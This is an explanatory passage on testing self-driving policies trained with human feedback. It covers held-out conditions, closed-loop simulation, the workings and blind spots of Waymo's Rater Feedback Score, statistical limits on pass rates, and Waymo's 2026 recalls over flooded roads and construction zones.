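A developer could choose which scenes to label by running the old and new policies on the same unlabelled scenes and sending raters those where the plans differ most. If tuning on dry roads has made the car overtake faster in heavy rain, the developer can see the change this way before anyone has labelled a rainy scene. Raters can then judge whether the new plan is better, and their answers provide the first labels for heavy rain.

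## Testing the policy in conditions no one rated

Human feedback from one set of conditions may improve the driving in others, leave it unchanged or make it worse. To find out which, a developer has to test the policy in conditions that no one rated.

### Holding out whole conditions

Machine learning researchers usually test a model on a random share of the data, which they keep out of training. With driving clips, this makes the test too easy. Suppose one storm produced 40 clips and the developer puts a random fifth of them in the test set. The policy then trains on 32 clips of the same flooded streets that appear in the 8 test clips. If it drives well in those 8, that is weak evidence that it will drive well in a different storm in a different city.

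A more useful test holds out a whole condition, such as a city, a type of weather or a kind of event. The developer removes every clip of that condition from the human labels, the reinforcement learning scenes and the data used to choose between versions of the policy. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one that drives best in snow, snow is no longer a held-out condition. The developer can still leave the condition in the recordings used for imitation. The test then measures whether feedback carries over to a condition the policy was trained on but nobody rated. Otherwise, it measures how well the policy drives in a condition that is new to it.

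The developer can measure the effect of the feedback by comparing three versions of the policy in each held-out condition. The success rates below are invented.

| Condition | Before feedback | Feedback from other conditions only | Feedback from all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Heavy rain | 80% | 76% | 88% |

In this test, feedback from other conditions produced most of the possible improvement in roadworks, so labeling more roadworks scenes would add little. The same feedback made driving in heavy rain worse, so labels from rainy scenes would be worth buying. Each held-out condition needs its own training run, but the runs can draw on the same set of labels.

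Developers also need to test combinations of conditions. A policy trained on labels from rainy days and dry nights may still drive badly on a rainy night. To test for this, a developer can hold out the labels from rainy nights and keep the other labels for rain and darkness. Waymo held out some cities for its hidden test set, but it did not hold out any of its 11 event categories.

The developer should report each condition separately, because an average can rise while driving in a rare condition gets much worse. If the success rate rises from 95% to 96% in 99% of scenes and falls from 90% to 50% in the other 1%, the overall rate still rises by about 0.6 percentage points.

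The people who judge the test should not have labelled the training data. If annotators mistake a two-way road for a one-way road, as some did in Sun and colleagues' study, the policy might learn to drive in the oncoming lane, and the same annotators might then approve of that driving. New raters can still repeat a mistake that comes from the instructions, so to test driving in snow, the developer could recruit people who regularly drive in it and ask them to give their own reasons for their judgments. The raters should judge the policy's current driving without knowing which version they are watching.

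### Driving in closed loop

Open-loop tests are easy to run, but they can rank policies wrongly. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, in a simulator reconstructed from real drives. The researchers varied how strongly the written reasoning influenced the plan. They measured open-loop error on 358 scenes, then let the policy drive for 10 seconds in each of 300 scenes. The policy passed a scene if the car stayed on the road and didn't cause a collision.

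| Influence of the reasoning | Change in open-loop error | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (original model) | 0 | 252 | 13 |
| Half | −10.3% | 254 | 10 |
| None | −3.3% | 243 | 21 |
| Set at each step by a trained controller | −16.5% | 262 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning brought the plans closer to the recorded drives, but the car caused more collisions in closed-loop tests, where its decisions affected what happened next. The trained controller did best on both measures, but the researchers ran each scene only once, so chance could account for some of its eight-scene lead over the next best setting. TakeAD's results also differed by test, with slightly worse open-loop distances but much better closed-loop driving.

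Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects replayed recordings as a sufficient test because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. Waymo uses a program called the Waymo Critic to look for undesirable driving in millions of road miles each week and tens of billions of simulated miles, more than people could ever watch. But a critic trained on the same labels as the policy may miss the same hazards, so people still need to review a sample of drives from each held-out condition, including drives the critic approved.

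A policy that drives into deep water may pass a closed-loop test if the simulator models water poorly. To correct the simulator, the developer can flood part of a test track to a known depth and measure how a real car behaves there.

### How the Rater Feedback Score works

Waymo's RFS compares a plan with the three trajectories that raters scored for the scene, at 3 seconds and at 5 seconds. Around each rated trajectory is a rectangular trust region, in which a plan earns the full human score. The region extends this far from the rated position:

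| Time | Sideways | Forwards or backwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

These limits apply when the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more. Below 1.4 m/s they are half as large, and between those speeds they grow in a straight line. For each rated trajectory and each time, the score is:

score = human score × 0.1^max(m - 1, 0)

The value m is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error divided by the sideways limit and the forward or backward error divided by its own limit. Inside the trust region, m is at most 1 and the plan keeps the full score. Outside it, the score shrinks by a factor of ten each time m rises by 1. RFS takes the best score among the three trajectories, averages the results for the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

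Suppose raters gave a trajectory a 10 and the car starts at 11 m/s or more. A plan matches the trajectory at 3 seconds but is 2.7 metres off to the side at 5 seconds, where the limit is 1.8 metres. Then m is 2.7/1.8 = 1.5, and the score at 5 seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.5 ≈ 3.16. If neither of the other trajectories gives a better score, the RFS is (10 + 3.16)/2 = 6.58.

RFS has an advantage over rule-based scores such as PDMS, which need the position of every hazard. Xu and colleagues add that PDMS heavily penalises leaving the road, even when a driver would reasonably do so in an emergency. With RFS, the raters consider both hazards and emergencies when they score the trajectories.

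### What RFS misses

RFS includes no collision check. If a top-rated path clears a parked car by 1 metre, a plan 1.5 metres closer at 5 seconds would hit the car and still score 10. The forward limit is looser. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph approaches deep water, and the top-rated trajectory brakes evenly to a stop 2 metres short of it in 5 seconds. A plan that brakes slightly less could be 2.5 metres ahead of that trajectory at 3 seconds and 7 metres ahead at 5 seconds. That would put the car 5 metres into the water, still moving at about 6 mph, yet the plan would also score 10. The limits depend on speed but not on the road surface, so they are no tighter in snow.

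The floor of 4 creates the opposite problem. A plan that gives a cyclist 1.5 metres more room than the top-rated path at 3 seconds, and 2.6 metres more at 5 seconds, scores only 4 unless another rated trajectory is closer. If the next lane is empty, this may be excellent driving, but it gets the same score as a plan that hits the cyclist. With only three rated trajectories per scene, many good plans could lose points this way. The floor also gives a 4 to a plan that exactly follows a trajectory raters scored 2.

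Nothing in the scene reacts to the plan either, and RFS doesn't measure how the policy would recover from its own errors. Xu and colleagues call the open-loop setup a limitation and say that simulating the sensors realistically would have taken too much computing.

RFS measures something different from distance to the recorded path. Across 19 submissions to Waymo's challenge, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between RFS and average distance error. WayNet had one of the lowest distance errors but a lower RFS than most, while HMVLM had a higher distance error than many and an RFS near the top.

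This disagreement doesn't establish that RFS is the better measure. To check, Xu and colleagues changed a model in ways they expected to help with difficult scenes. RFS rose from 7.14 to 7.22 after training on Waymo's difficult scenes, to 7.30 with more cameras and to 7.39 when the model generated several plans. They also examined individual scenes. A more direct check would have new raters score the model's plans and compare their scores with RFS for each driving condition.

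### Current scores on the hidden test set

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reports the highest score in the papers published by October 2026, 8.135, for Alpamayo 1.5 with its trained controller. The next best methods in the paper's comparison are DriveMA-4B (8.079), NTR (8.046) and RAP (8.043). Poutine, which was trained directly on RFS and won the 2025 challenge, scored 7.986, so the best published score has risen by about 0.15 since then.

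These gaps are small for a test of 1,505 scenes. If the standard deviation of scores across scenes is 2, each method's average has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly as large as the gap between the top two methods. Both methods were tested on the same scenes, so the comparison may be more precise than this suggests, but checking would require their scores for each scene.

The leading system had scored 8.303 on 358 validation frames. The researchers chose the version of the controller that did best on those frames, which would tend to inflate that score. This and the new cities in the test set could each explain some of the drop on the test set. The controller added only 0.067 to the unmodified model's validation score, so most of the result comes from the driving model the team started with.

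An overall score near 8 also gives little information about the worst scenes. A policy could reach 8.135 by scoring about 8 everywhere, or by scoring 10 in 69% of scenes and 4 in the other 31%. The benchmark averages the scores within each of the 11 categories and then averages the categories, so common categories don't dominate, but a rare condition within a category still has little effect on the overall score. If flooded roads made up 5% of the debris scenes and a policy's score on all of them fell from 8 to 4, its overall RFS would drop by only 0.018.

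### How many clean trials are enough

A policy that passes every trial in a condition may still fail there. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 - p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05 ≈ -3

When p is small, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, which gives

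p ≈ 3/n

Waymo's 479 validation segments average about 44 per category, and its 1,505 test segments average about 137.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 44 | 6.8% |
| 137 | 2.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A policy that passes every test in one validation category could therefore still fail in nearly 7% of similar scenes. If a fleet met such scenes 1,000 times a year, it could fail almost 70 times. A single failure in testing raises the limit to about 4.7/n. After one failure in 300 trials, the developer would need about 174 more passes to bring the limit back down to 1%.

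The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a developer creates 300 simulated drives from recordings of 10 floods, and the policy behaves the same way in every version of a given flood. The 300 passes then count as only 10, and the policy could still fail in about 26% of new floods. Testing in new places and new storms therefore provides more evidence than testing further variations of the same recording.

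When a developer tests many conditions, some will show no failures by luck. If a policy failed 6.6% of the time in each of the 198 conditions from the earlier budget, and the developer ran 44 trials per condition, about 10 conditions would show no failures. The developer shouldn't open those 10 to customers without running a new set of trials in them.

A developer comparing two policies needs about 680 separate scenes for each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 90% to 85%. Fewer are enough if both policies drive the same scenes. Even with 300 drives in each of the 198 conditions, people would have to judge 59,400 drives, which would take 1,980 hours at 2 minutes each. A program could do most of the judging, with people reviewing the drives it flags and a random sample of the others.

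### Waymo's 2026 recalls

Waymo searched its logs for difficult scenes using rules that included flooded roads and construction closures. In 2026, the company recalled its robotaxis over both. Waymo has not disclosed what part human feedback played in training these cars, so the recalls are not evidence about that method in particular. They do show that a developer can know about a condition and still have cars that fail in it.

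In May, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the report, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on April 20, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report.

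The car had detected the water, so a test of perception alone could have missed the problem. The test has to continue until the car stops or enters the water. Slowing without stopping is also the kind of error that can receive the maximum RFS, as in the earlier example.

The construction recall involved more than one kind of mistake. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed these to the software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began updating the vehicles' software on June 16 and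 resumed freeway driving on June 25.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo still had no final remedy.

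A single pass rate for "construction" would combine ramp signs, cones and closed lanes, although a policy may handle one well and another badly. When a developer fixes such a failure, it should test the new software on some kinds of closure, and in some cities, that it didn't use to develop the fix. Waymo may have done this, but the recall report doesn't describe its tests. It also doesn't give the number of construction zones the cars handled correctly, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate before or after the update.

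NHTSA is investigating whether a software update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo had reported that it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. Closed lanes and floods make up a tiny share of the miles behind that figure, so even if it is correct, it is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle them. Keeping cars out of a condition is sensible when tests there are poor or too few, but it requires predicting where the condition will occur. Weather controls can keep a car off a road that floods in heavy rain, but not off one flooded by a burst water main on a clear day.
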